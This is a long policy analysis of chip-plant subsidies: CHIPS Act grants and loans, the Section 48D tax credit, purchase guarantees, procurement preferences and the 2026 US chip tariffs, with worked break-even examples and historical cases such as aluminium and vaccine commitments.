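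Salkić and colleagues had another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check a sample of 500 items. It judged 76.0% valid, or 92.6% including partly valid ones. The 37 invalid items came from documents about other companies, so GPT-4o had not invented them. But they did not measure how many real risks the software missed, which matters more for a warning system.

The test of the software's rankings was weaker. One expert per company chose and ranked the ten most important risks and the ten best opportunities, but the expert picked from the software's top 100 and could see its scores. The average correlation between the experts' and the software's rankings was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only ten items in a list, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance, and six of the ten lists fell below that. The software's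 main finding, that trade restrictions threaten all five companies, is plausible, but the scoring formula already gave geopolitical risks the highest weight.

The software has run only once, on one batch of documents, and does not yet monitor continuously. It reads only English, so it missed much of what Air Liquide, a French company, publishes. A newer model would probably sort the items better than GPT-4o did in early 2025. But annual reports seldom give a plant's monthly capacity, its inventory or the names of its suppliers' suppliers, so officials would still have to ask for those.

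## Grants, tax credits and loans for building fabs

Once officials have found a step where firms won't build enough capacity, they can help fund a plant through a tax credit, a grant or a loan. These differ in how much they affect the foundry's decision whether to build and how much taxpayers lose if the plant fails.

### Three ways to change a $20 billion decision

With a 35% investment tax credit, the $20 billion plant costs the foundry $13 billion. The foundry breaks even when 6 + 26*p* equals 13, which requires a 27% chance of high demand instead of 54%. If it estimates the chance at 40%, it now expects to gain $3.4 billion. The government pays $7 billion whether demand is high or low.

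Officials choose which project gets a grant and set the amount. If the chance of high demand is 40%, the foundry is $3.6 billion short, so a grant of that size would just cover the gap.

The effect of a loan depends on what the lender can claim. If the foundry must repay the loan whatever happens, low demand costs it as much as it would without the loan, and the foundry gains only from a lower interest rate. If the lender can claim only the plant's profits, taxpayers take on part of the loss. The table assumes that interest only makes up for the delay in repayment.

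| Support | Foundry, high demand | Foundry, low demand | Break-even chance | Public cost, high demand | Public cost, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$12bn | −$14bn | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| $3.6bn grant | +$15.6bn | −$10.4bn | 40% | $3.6bn | $3.6bn |
| 35% tax credit | +$19bn | −$7bn | 27% | $7bn | $7bn |
| $12bn loan, repaid only from the plant's profits | +$12bn | −$8bn | 40% | 0 | $6bn |
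| $12bn loan, repaid whatever happens | +$12bn | −$14bn | 54% | 0 | 0 |

At a 40% chance of high demand, the first loan costs taxpayers $3.6 billion on average, the same as the grant, but they pay only in a slump. The tax credit costs $7 billion, almost twice as much. It spares officials from having to work out what the foundry really expects, but it also means that a foundry that sees a 60% chance of high demand collects the same amount for a plant it might have built anyway.

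The credit can also lead the foundry to build a plant that isn't worth its cost to society. If the plant brings others $10 billion of benefits when demand is high, as in the earlier example, society breaks even at a 39% chance of high demand, but with a 35% credit the foundry also builds at a 30% chance. A credit of about 19% would make the foundry's break-even point match society's. The 35% rate would be right only if the benefits to others were about $26 billion.

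This assumes that the foundry must decide now or never. If it can wait a year to learn what demand will be and still claim the credit, it builds immediately only if it sees at least an 80% chance of high demand, not much lower than the 93% it required without any credit. If the credit expires during that year, the threshold drops to 46%, so a firm deadline can speed up the decision more than the credit itself does.

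### How the CHIPS Act awards work

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip plants and their suppliers. By January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion and lent $5.5 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic, 20% for leading-edge memory and 10% for current-generation and mature chips. The rest presumably went to packaging and materials.

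Intel won the largest grant, $7.9 billion. Only TSMC and SK hynix also took loans, of $5 billion and $500 million respectively, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Both companies were profitable and could probably have borrowed elsewhere, so the loans mainly save them interest, unless the lender can claim only the new plants' profits.

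The awards covered between 4.6% and 38.8% of each project's expected cost, with a median of 14.2%. For the $20 billion plant, the median award would be $2.8 billion, too little to persuade a foundry that sees a 40% chance of high demand. But companies could also claim the tax credit, and with the original 25% credit added, the foundry would break even at about a 24% chance of high demand.

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) points out that when a project earns less than expected, investors typically bear more of the cost under a tax credit than under a grant. In the United States, the credit's larger size works against this, because it now puts 35% of a plant's cost at public risk, compared with a median of 14% for awards.

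For 27 of the 40 projects, Commerce also negotiated a share of any profits above a threshold. A grant with this condition can work like the first loan in the table. If the foundry had to return the whole grant when demand was high, it would need $6 billion up front instead of $3.6 billion, and taxpayers would lose the money only if demand slumped.

Commerce pays as companies complete agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing tools or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a follow-up audit published in August, describes three kinds of date. A company that misses the "anticipated completion date" loses nothing. If it misses the later "due date", it loses the payment for that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the "clawback date", Commerce may demand back what it has already paid. These rules protect taxpayers fairly well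 if a plant is never finished, but much less if a finished plant loses its customers.

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the grant money it had awarded. Some of these payments probably did not depend on milestones. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay Intel $5.7 billion promptly, in a deal that gave the government Intel shares, and dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached. If Intel had received the full $5.7 billion by April, it accounts for more than two-fifths of the money paid out.

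Twelve more companies had signed preliminary terms by January 2025, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of final awards to any of them as of June 2026. GAO lists awards to two of the twelve, Bosch and Powerex, by mid-July. The delay matters more to the companies than to the programme, since the twelve together stood to receive about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed.

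Seven of the nine awards Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 involve mining, refining metals or making magnets. USA Rare Earth received $277 million and a $1.3 billion loan. These inputs may be chokepoints in the supply chain, but the projects won't add any chipmaking capacity themselves. Commerce also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had set aside for chip research, although one of the better arguments for public funding is that knowledge from research spreads between firms.

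### Plants that waited for their awards

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The Commerce Department invited applications in February 2023 and agreed to its first preliminary terms that December. It announced its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the signing.

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023, before it had preliminary terms for a federal award, it postponed full-scale production until 2025. Industry media reported that Samsung had pressed the government to pay sooner, and they suggested that the wait had contributed to the delay. Samsung signed preliminary terms in April 2024 and received its final award, worth up to $4.7 billion, that December.

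In January 2024, TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year, which it said was partly due to uncertainty about its government award. The award was finalized that November. By December 2025, TSMC was reportedly bringing the fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the change to demand from AI customers. The slow award may have delayed TSMC, but a shortage of skilled workers also delayed its first Arizona fab, and strong demand seems to have affected the schedule more than the grant did.

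A company that starts building without an award weakens its claim to need one. For materials and equipment projects, Commerce's criteria include how far a project depends on public support to be viable in the United States. Officials who test for this waste less money on plants that firms would build anyway, but the test also gives firms a reason to delay construction while they wait for a decision. A tax credit avoids this problem because a firm that meets the published rules can count on the money and start work.

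### Section 48D and the end of 2026

The CHIPS Act also created the tax credit in Section 48D of the tax code, for plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The rate was originally 25%, but in July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that enters service after the end of 2025. A company that owes less tax than its credit is worth can take the difference in cash, so a new firm with no profits can also benefit.

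The company claims the tax credit once the property is in service, so it bears the loss itself if it abandons a half-built plant. If it finishes the plant and demand is then lower than expected, taxpayers have already paid part of the cost.

To qualify for the Section 48D tax credit, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that it can do this by starting significant physical work, such as pouring foundations, or by spending at least 5% of the property's final cost. Clearing the site or getting permits doesn't count as physical work. Either way, the company must then keep the project moving, but Treasury rules give it up to ten years to put the plant into service.

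The deadline therefore requires much less commitment than it appears to. The foundry in the example could spend $1 billion in December 2026, find out over the next year whether demand is high, and only then commit the other $19 billion. Assuming a 40% chance of high demand, and that the foundry loses the $1 billion if demand is low, this plan is worth about $6.3 billion, compared with $3.4 billion for building everything at once and $4.4 billion for waiting and letting the credit lapse. A rush of groundbreakings in late 2026 would show that companies wanted to keep the credit available, but many might still be undecided about the fabs.

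Congress had not extended the credit by late November 2026, although the leaders of both parties on the Senate's tax-writing committee had repeated in August that they wanted to (Senate Finance Committee, *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). According to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026), an extension could go into the bill Congress must pass before government funding runs out on 11 December. But the Democrats, who gained seats in the midterm elections, might prefer to negotiate in the new year. Congress often lets tax breaks expire and later restores them retroactively, and companies that expect this have less reason to hurry.

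The credit has no cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build. Congress's official estimate in 2022 was $24.3 billion over ten years. The libertarian Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* calculates that official figures now imply more than $70 billion, even if the credit expires on schedule. That is well above the $39 billion for the whole grant programme. The paper also cites an outside estimate of $205.6 billion, based on announced investments, but considers it too high. Intel recorded $5.4 billion in credits in 2025, seven times what it recorded in CHIPS grants that year.

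### Would the companies have built anyway?

The Cato Institute opposes the credit and argues that most of the money rewards investment that would have happened without it. Spending on building factories for computers, electronics and electrical goods rose from about $7 billion a year in early 2021 to a yearly rate of $45 billion by the time the Act became law in August 2022. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, Intel had broken ground on new Arizona fabs in September 2021, and Samsung and Texas Instruments had announced Texas fabs in November 2021. The Cato Institute also cites an analysis by Jack Salmon. By his count, 65% of the grant money he could match to announcements went to projects that companies had announced before the Act was signed, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced.

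Tax credits cost more per extra plant when more of the plants would have been built without them. Each $20 billion plant earns $7 billion in credits, whether or not the company needed them to build it. If 65% of the plants would have gone ahead anyway, taxpayers pay $20 billion in credits for each extra plant, which is its entire construction cost. If the share is 27%, they pay about $9.6 billion.

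The true share may lie between these figures, because firms that announced projects while Congress was debating the bill might have been counting on it to pass. The Cato Institute replies that the credit excluded money spent before the Act became law, so a firm that hoped for it should have waited. But a chipmaker that began constructing a fab in 2021 could still have expected help paying for the tools, which cost more than the building. An announcement is also a weak commitment, as Samsung's changing schedule in Taylor suggests.

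Erten and colleagues, in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper also published in 2026, looked for signs that firms anticipated the Act. They had no data on individual plants, so they used employment by county and industry from 2015 to early 2025. They first compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with other high-tech counties that had none. They then compared the 83 counties with fabs to counties with only other kinds of chip facility, such as design offices. In each comparison, any difference that emerged after the policy news can be attributed to the policy if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

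Chip employment rose by about 110 jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, or roughly 12% in both. Multiplying by the number of counties gives about 15,000–16,000 jobs nationwide. The rise began around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and was largely over by the time the Act became law. Shares in American chipmakers had jumped in May 2021, the day after that earlier version was filed. Construction employment also rose, by 136 jobs per county in the first comparison and 203 in the second.

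Two economists who commented on the published version were not fully convinced. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties initially had almost no chip workers, so subtracting their change from that of the chip counties makes little difference. The method therefore mostly measures how much chip employment grew. He found that chip employment grew faster than employment in similar industries, but the worldwide chip shortage could also explain that. German chip employment followed much the same path without an American subsidy, once he removed jumps caused by changes in how officials classified factories.

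Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, months before the hiring began, and that there was no similar rise in Canada. But Canada's industry is about a tenth the size of the American one, so the comparison is weak evidence. Chodorow-Reich also suggested that the shortage may have led firms to expand, while the promised subsidies led them to do so in the United States. This seems the most plausible reading, given that executives at the time talked about both the shortage and the subsidies.

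The other commentator, Pinelopi Goldberg, noted that nearly all the job gains had disappeared by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel, one of the main beneficiaries. According to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*, chip employment fell from 200,000–205,000 to about 190,000 by early 2025. Goldberg also suggested that firms may have hired to strengthen their bids for awards.

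Jobs are a poor measure of capacity because a modern fab employs few people relative to its cost. The study covers the years when firms were expecting money, and most grants came after the hiring. It therefore can't show whether the Act increased wafer production.

Additionality also depends on whether the aim is more chips or chips made in a safer place. *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring $640 Billion* (Tech Times, 2026), a trade press report, puts the cost of building a fab in the United States at least 30% above that in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. If the $20 billion plant would cost $26 billion in Arizona, a 35% credit would cut that to $16.9 billion. The credit could then determine where a foundry builds, even if it adds nothing to world capacity.

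The evidence on whether the Chips Act shifted hiring to the United States is mixed. *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025), by Revelio Labs, a company that sells employment data, reports that the Act's main beneficiaries placed a growing share of their job advertisements in the United States after it passed, but that this share later fell. Taiwan's share was rising, partly because TSMC was expanding there to meet AI demand.

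### Europe's first-of-a-kind plants

European Union law restricts the subsidies national governments may give companies, but the European Commission has allowed exceptions for chip plants that are the first of their kind in Europe. The national government pays most or all of the aid. It has to show that the company wouldn't build without the aid, which may cover only the gap between the project's costs and what the company can expect to earn. The Commission has to estimate that gap largely from the company's own figures. In the example, a foundry that sees a 40% chance of high demand could get $3.6 billion, about half of what the American credit would pay.

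A plant can qualify for aid even if its technology is old elsewhere. In August 2024 the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid, about half of the cost, for a fab in Dresden that TSMC owns with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The fab will use 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes, which TSMC had been running in Taiwan for years, and production was due to start by the end of 2027. It should help European carmakers in a chip shortage but won't make logic dies for the latest AI accelerators.

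In 2023 Germany offered Intel €9.9 billion towards two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg that were to cost more than €30 billion. Intel, which was losing money and short of outside customers, postponed the project by two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland. Aid covering about a third of the cost would lower the chance of success needed to break even in the $20 billion example to about 28%. Intel either thought its chance was lower than that or could no longer afford the other two-thirds.

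Other European projects also stalled. Wolfspeed shelved a plant in the German state of Saarland in 2024. STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries' planned joint fab at Crolles, for which the Commission had approved French aid, was reportedly on hold by early 2025. Germany had not paid Intel any of the €9.9 billion, so its taxpayers lost little money in Magdeburg. But more than three years passed between Intel's announcement and the cancellation, and Germany might have tried to attract another chipmaker in that time.

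### From announcements to chips

The American chip industry's trade association counts $640 billion of announced investment in the United States, according to Tech Times. Companies can easily change an announcement and sometimes have political reasons to enlarge it. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that awards worth 4% or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4% by announcing bigger projects, and Micron's award rose by $275 million. By July 2026 no company had publicly given up any of its award to reach 4%.

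Actual spending has grown much less. Erten and colleagues found that 23 American chip companies' total spending on property, plant and equipment rose in 2021 and 2022 and was then roughly flat through 2024. The total excludes TSMC and Samsung, which have two of the largest building programmes. Spending on factory buildings roughly doubled between mid-2021 and mid-2024, to almost $150 billion a year, but that figure covers all kinds of factories, including battery plants.

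GAO reports that by July 2025 companies had filed completion reports for 24 of 161 milestones, and Commerce had certified one of the 40 projects as complete, a leading-edge logic fab in Arizona. TSMC now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona. By April 2026 companies had met every milestone that was due, but some companies were behind their anticipated dates. One company had agreed with Commerce to finish two projects two years later than planned so that it could add a third that would open sooner.

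Under the amended agreement, Intel's six projects count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and completion no longer requires a working plant. Commerce estimated that the original 40 projects would raise the American share of the world's leading-edge logic production from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. Those 40 include Intel's fab in Ohio, which Intel has postponed from 2026 to 2030 and in July 2025 said it might cancel if it couldn't find more customers.

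## Purchase commitments, public procurement and tariffs

Grants and tax credits make a plant cheaper to build, but they don't bring in orders, as Intel's trouble in Ohio shows. A government can buy chips itself or promise to, and it can use tariffs to push private buyers towards local fabs.

### Six ways to act on demand

| Instrument | What the government does | What it pays if demand is low |
|---|---|---|
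| Ordinary purchase | Buys the chips it needs, when it needs them | The market price for its usual quantity |
| Buying preference | Favours local chips when it compares bids | A somewhat higher price for the same quantity |
| Take-or-pay contract | Agrees to pay for a fixed quantity even if it doesn't take delivery | The full contract sum |
| Price floor | Makes up the difference when the market price falls below an agreed level | The difference, on each chip sold |
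| Capacity reservation | Pays for the right to use part of a plant | The reservation fee |
| Advance market commitment | Promises in advance to add a fixed sum to the price of each unit that buyers order | Little, because buyers order few units |

An ordinary purchase does little for a foundry that is deciding whether to build, because the order comes only once the plant is running. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays even if it orders no chips, which protects the foundry against a lack of orders. A price floor protects only against low prices, so a plant with no customers collects nothing from it. Reserving capacity also gives the buyer a place in the queue when chips are scarce, which is partly why Nvidia paid TSMC in advance in 2021.

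A government can also set a price floor on imports. In August 2026 President Trump ordered minimum import prices and a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers and solar panels, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces tariffs, minimum prices on polysilicon imports* (2026). The companies that buy polysilicon, rather than taxpayers, pay the extra cost of this kind of floor.

### An $8 billion promise

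Suppose the government promises to pay the foundry in the $20 billion example $8 billion if demand is low. The foundry's return when demand is low rises from $6 billion to $14 billion, and its return when demand is high stays at $32 billion. It breaks even when 14 + 18*p* = 20, which requires a 33% chance of high demand instead of 54%.

If the chance of high demand is 40%, the government has a 60% chance of paying $8 billion, so the promise costs $4.8 billion on average. The 35% tax credit costs $7 billion whether or not demand is high.

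| Chance of high demand | Built with the promise? | Average public cost | Built with the tax credit? | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| 30% | No | 0 | Yes | $7bn |
| 40% | Yes | $4.8bn | Yes | $7bn |
| 60% | Yes | $3.2bn | Yes | $7bn |
| 80% | Yes | $1.6bn | Yes | $7bn |

The promise wastes less money on plants that would have been built anyway, because confident foundries tend to be the ones that never need the money. But the comparison makes the promise look slightly better than it is, because the credit also persuades less confident foundries to build. To match the credit's break-even chance of 27%, the government would have to promise about $9.6 billion. At a 40% chance of high demand, that would still cost only about $5.7 billion on average.

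The promise is much weaker if the foundry can wait a year to learn what demand will be. The foundry then builds immediately only if it sees at least an 85% chance of high demand, compared with 93% without any support. A deadline doesn't help, because the promise pays out only when demand is low, and a foundry that had waited would not build in that case anyway. A deadline works better for the tax credit, which also pays when demand is high. The government could get a foundry that sees a 60% chance of high demand to build at once only by promising about $12.4 billion, most of the $14 billion the foundry stands to lose.

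### The bill, the sales effort and the specification

When the promise falls due, the government pays $8 billion, compared with $7 billion for the credit. If it has made the same promise for five AI chip plants, one slump would probably trigger all five, and it would owe $40 billion just as its tax revenue was falling. That is well above the $24 billion total implied by the average cost of $4.8 billion per plant. The government also pays nothing on the day officials sign a promise, which makes it tempting to sign too many unless the budget records the expected cost at the start.

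The foundry may also try less hard to find customers. Suppose the contract guarantees it a profit of $14 billion when demand is low. If the foundry raised its own profit from $6 billion to $8 billion by winning carmakers' orders, the government would save $2 billion and the foundry would gain nothing. The foundry keeps a reason to sell if the contract covers only part of the shortfall or pays a fixed sum. But a fixed sum requires a definition of low demand that the foundry can't influence, such as one based on an industry-wide price index, and no such index exists for the newest wafers.

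Specifying the product may be harder still, because the plant will take three to five years to reach full output. If the contract names today's accelerator, the government may have to buy an obsolete chip. It could promise to buy wafers without specifying the chip, but a foundry can't make useful wafers without a design. The government would then need its own chip designs, or would have to resell its share of the plant's capacity to chip designers during a slump, competing with the foundry it was trying to help.

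### Integrated circuits, aluminium and vaccines

The American military and space programmes were the first large customers for integrated circuits, chips that hold several components on one piece of silicon. The Air Force bought them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile, and NASA for the Apollo spacecraft's computer. These were mostly ordinary purchases of chips the agencies needed themselves. The agencies paid high prices and set demanding reliability standards, and military buyers often wanted a second supplier for the same part.

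John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) reports that the military bought all of the American output of integrated circuits in 1962, worth about $4 million, at an average price of $50 each. By 1968 output was worth $312 million, the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the military's share had fallen to 37%. Those figures imply that the number of chips grew from about 80,000 to more than 130 million. Early orders gave manufacturers practice, which lowered their costs until civilian buyers could afford chips. Military orders were probably not the only cause, since firms also cut prices to win commercial customers.

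Early orders could help a new process today in the same way, and Intel badly needs a customer willing to go first. But in 1962 the government was the only buyer, while modern leading-edge processes have large civilian buyers from the start. A firm could also enter the market then for a tiny fraction of what a fab costs now.

The Korean War aluminium programme is a closer match for the $8 billion promise. The US government wanted more metal for aircraft, but producers feared a glut once the war ended. Under the Defense Production Act, the government signed contracts with Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser for new smelters. For about five years after a smelter opened, its owner could sell the government any metal that it couldn't sell elsewhere. In return, the companies had to offer part of their output to smaller manufacturers that had no smelters. The companies could also write off the cost of their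 plants unusually fast for tax purposes.

American output roughly doubled, from about 720,000 short tons in 1950 to nearly 1.6 million in 1955. It is hard to say how much of this increase the guarantee caused, because the tax relief and the wartime boom would also have raised output. When demand weakened in 1957 and 1958, the producers used their right to sell to the government, which had to buy hundreds of thousands of tons. The government still held a large surplus in 1965, when the Johnson administration threatened to sell some of it and the producers withdrew a price increase.

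Smelters resemble fabs in their high fixed costs and small number of owners. The great difference is that aluminium keeps. The government could store metal for a decade and then sell it, whereas an AI accelerator loses much of its value within a few years. A guarantee for chips would therefore probably cost more per dollar promised. (Washington now uses tariffs to encourage smelting. Chen (2026), in *Trump offers tariff relief to aluminum producers investing in US smelters*, describes lower import duties for companies that expand American capacity.)

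The pneumococcal vaccine scheme was instead meant to get drug companies to build plants to supply poor countries, which could not pay enough to bring about that investment themselves. The vaccine protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Under contracts that began in 2010, companies agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and received an extra $3.50 on the early doses until they had used up their share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 15% of the target of 200 million doses a year, so each could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

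*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It also finds that coverage in poor countries reached the world average about five years faster than it did for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two vaccines differ in other ways. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that much of the money went to big companies for vaccines they had already developed.

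That criticism matters less for a fab, because the aim is also to get more of an existing product. Kremer and colleagues stress that when a product is nearly ready, the contract has to secure capacity. But the vaccine fund paid when clinics ordered doses and guaranteed only a small part of early sales, so the companies kept most of the demand risk. In the $20 billion example, a similar commitment might pay the foundry an extra $9 billion if demand is high and nothing if it is low. At a 40% chance of high demand, the expected payment would close the $3.6 billion gap, and taxpayers would never pay for unwanted chips. However, the foundry could still lose $14 billion, and a firm that fears bankruptcy might turn the offer down.

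### How much governments buy

A government can promise to buy a plant's chips without much risk if it uses most of them. But in comments to the White House budget office in March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put direct sales to government at 0.9% of chip revenue worldwide and about 1.7% in the United States, or less than $2.3 billion a year. An $8 billion promise is therefore worth about three and a half years of direct purchases by the US government.

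These figures leave out chips inside computers and data centres. The federal government also spent about $10 billion in a year on IT hardware, $14 billion on cloud computing and $5.4 billion on telecom services. Even if all of this had been spent on chips, the total would be about $32 billion, less than 5% of the $725 billion that hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026. The true share is much lower, since chips made up about a third of the value of electronic systems in 2021.

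A government that promises to buy a leading-edge plant's output will mostly be promising to buy chips it has no use for, so it would be insuring the plant against unsold output. It could limit the bill by letting hyperscalers sign the main contracts and paying only for the chips they don't buy, but the hyperscalers would then have less reason to commit to large purchases.

Public buyers have more influence over smaller markets, such as chips for military equipment, where orders that would be a tiny share of TSMC's sales can keep a supplier in business.

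### Buying preferences in China, Europe and the United States

China deducts 20% from the price of a domestic product when it compares government bids, according to a trade body. A domestic bidder can therefore charge up to 25% more than a foreign rival and still win.

A preference like this costs little per product. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $330 worth of chips and American-made chips would cost 30% more. The laptop's price would rise to about $1,100, which a 20% deduction would reduce to $880 when the government compares bids. The federal government buys about 1.3 million laptops a year, so switching all of them would cost it roughly $130 million a year. But those laptops would contain only about $430 million worth of chips at the old prices, so the orders would do little to justify a leading-edge fab.

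The American trade body wants procurement rules that favour American-made chips, and money to help designers move existing products from foreign fabs. It also asks the US government to coordinate its buying with friendly governments to create a larger market than any one of them could alone. It warns that American capacity probably can't meet national demand for the foreseeable future, and that making the whole supply chain domestic would cost too much. It therefore wants agencies to keep buying from allies, and wants chips designed by American companies and made by allied foundries to qualify under the rules. Many of its members design such chips and would benefit, but a strict American-only rule would also leave agencies unable to buy some products.

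The European Commission describes the EU's first Chips Act as mostly a supply-side law, and its proposed Chips Act 2.0 puts more weight on demand. To give European chip designers their first customers, the proposal would use "innovation procurement", in which public bodies order products that are new to the market, and competitions to solve large technical problems. Public buyers could also consider security of supply alongside price when buying equipment for essential services or critical infrastructure.

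The memorandum says that tenders "may" include this criterion, so a hospital or power company could still choose the cheapest bid. It does not guarantee any chipmaker a minimum quantity or price. A foundry could not use it to show a bank evidence of future income, though a young design firm might benefit a good deal from a well-known first customer.

The Commission also expects a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to increase demand for AI chips by encouraging new data centres. For several years those data centres will mostly buy chips made outside Europe. The advanced European plant the Commission hopes for would begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

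### The American chip tariff of January 2026

Tariffs affect the private buyers who account for nearly all demand. On 14 January 2026 Trump ordered a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products that contain them. He did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The chips covered include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*).

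The tariff is very narrow. It applies only to chips within two bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Both bands have upper limits, so a faster accelerator such as Rubin falls outside them. The Federal Register's text of the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), also exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. A data centre qualifies for the exemption only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work.

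Because of its many exemptions, the tariff falls mainly on chips not meant for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Trump had earlier said that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the government took 25%, and the tariff looks like a way to collect that money. The proclamation rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. A tariff on re-exported chips gives companies little reason to build fabs in the United States.

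The proclamation also describes a possible second phase, with a "significant" tariff on a much broader range of chips and lower rates for companies that invest in American production. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect to pay (Yonhap, *Lutnick*, 2026). *Forget the RAM crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the government was also considering tariffs on laptops and games consoles containing foreign chips.

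The data-centre exemption is under review. Commerce was due to report to the president on that market by 1 July but had still not published a report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that applying the tariff to data centres would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents big technology companies that would pay the tariff, and losses on that scale seem plausible only if the government also extended the tariff to newer chips.

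### What Taiwan has secured

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan also agreed on how any broader tariff would treat Taiwanese chipmakers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a Taiwanese company building new capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity without paying the Section 232 duty. Once construction is finished, the duty-free limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

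Suppose a company builds an Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. It may import the chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction, and from 30,000 afterwards. Once the fab is running at full capacity, its 20,000 wafers bring the total back to 50,000, so the company can supply American customers with as many chips as before without paying duty.

The larger allowance depends on planned capacity and lasts for an approved construction period. A company could gain by announcing a large fab and building it slowly, unless Commerce checks its progress. The department's summary doesn't explain how officials will compare the capacity of a 2 nm fab with imports of older chips, and the method they use could change the allowance considerably.

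Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, says imports above the quota will face a tariff of at most 15%, with no other duties added, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. If Washington sets a lower general rate, Taiwan will get that rate. She also says that companies building plants in America will be able to import materials and equipment for them duty-free, although the two sides were still negotiating the list of exempt goods in late November. In June, CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) quoted her as wanting the tariff to start as late as possible so that the two sides could settle these details first.

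All of these terms offer relief from a tariff that does not yet exist. On 26 November, Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reported that Washington had still not announced the broader chip tariff. A company that imports $10 billion worth of chips a year under its quota would save $1.5 billion annually if the tariff were 15%, and nothing if it were zero. A foundry that has to approve a $20 billion plant now must therefore guess future trade policy as well as future demand.

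In exchange, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, which puts much of the financial risk on Taiwan's taxpayers. If TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona counts toward the investment pledge, it would cover 40% of it. But TSMC has strong commercial reasons to expand there, and Cheng says companies decide on these investments themselves, so it is unclear how much of the $250 billion would have been invested without the agreement.

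### More chips or the same chips elsewhere

A foundry can respond to a tariff by building capacity in the United States that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan. Suppose it has $20 billion, enough to build capacity for 40,000 wafers a month in Taiwan. To avoid the tariff, it spends half the money in Arizona, where the same capacity costs 30% more. It gets 20,000 wafers a month in Taiwan and about 15,400 in Arizona, so world output is about 4,600 wafers a month lower. If the foundry raises its budget to $23 billion, it can build the full 40,000, but the extra $3 billion adds no output beyond what the original budget would have bought in Taiwan.

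A tariff can lead a foundry to build a plant if it raises the plant's profit when demand is low. If American customers bought from the $20 billion plant in a slump to avoid the duty, its low-demand profit might rise from $6 billion to $10 billion, and the foundry would break even at a 45% chance of high demand instead of 54%. However, the plant would take those orders from fabs abroad, whose owners would then have less reason to expand. If TSMC owned both the American plant and the fabs abroad, part of the plant's gain would come from its own fabs' sales. The tariff would also raise prices, so American customers would buy fewer chips.

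Moving production may still be worth the cost for security reasons, especially if the tariff protects plants that could supply the country during a blockade of Taiwan.

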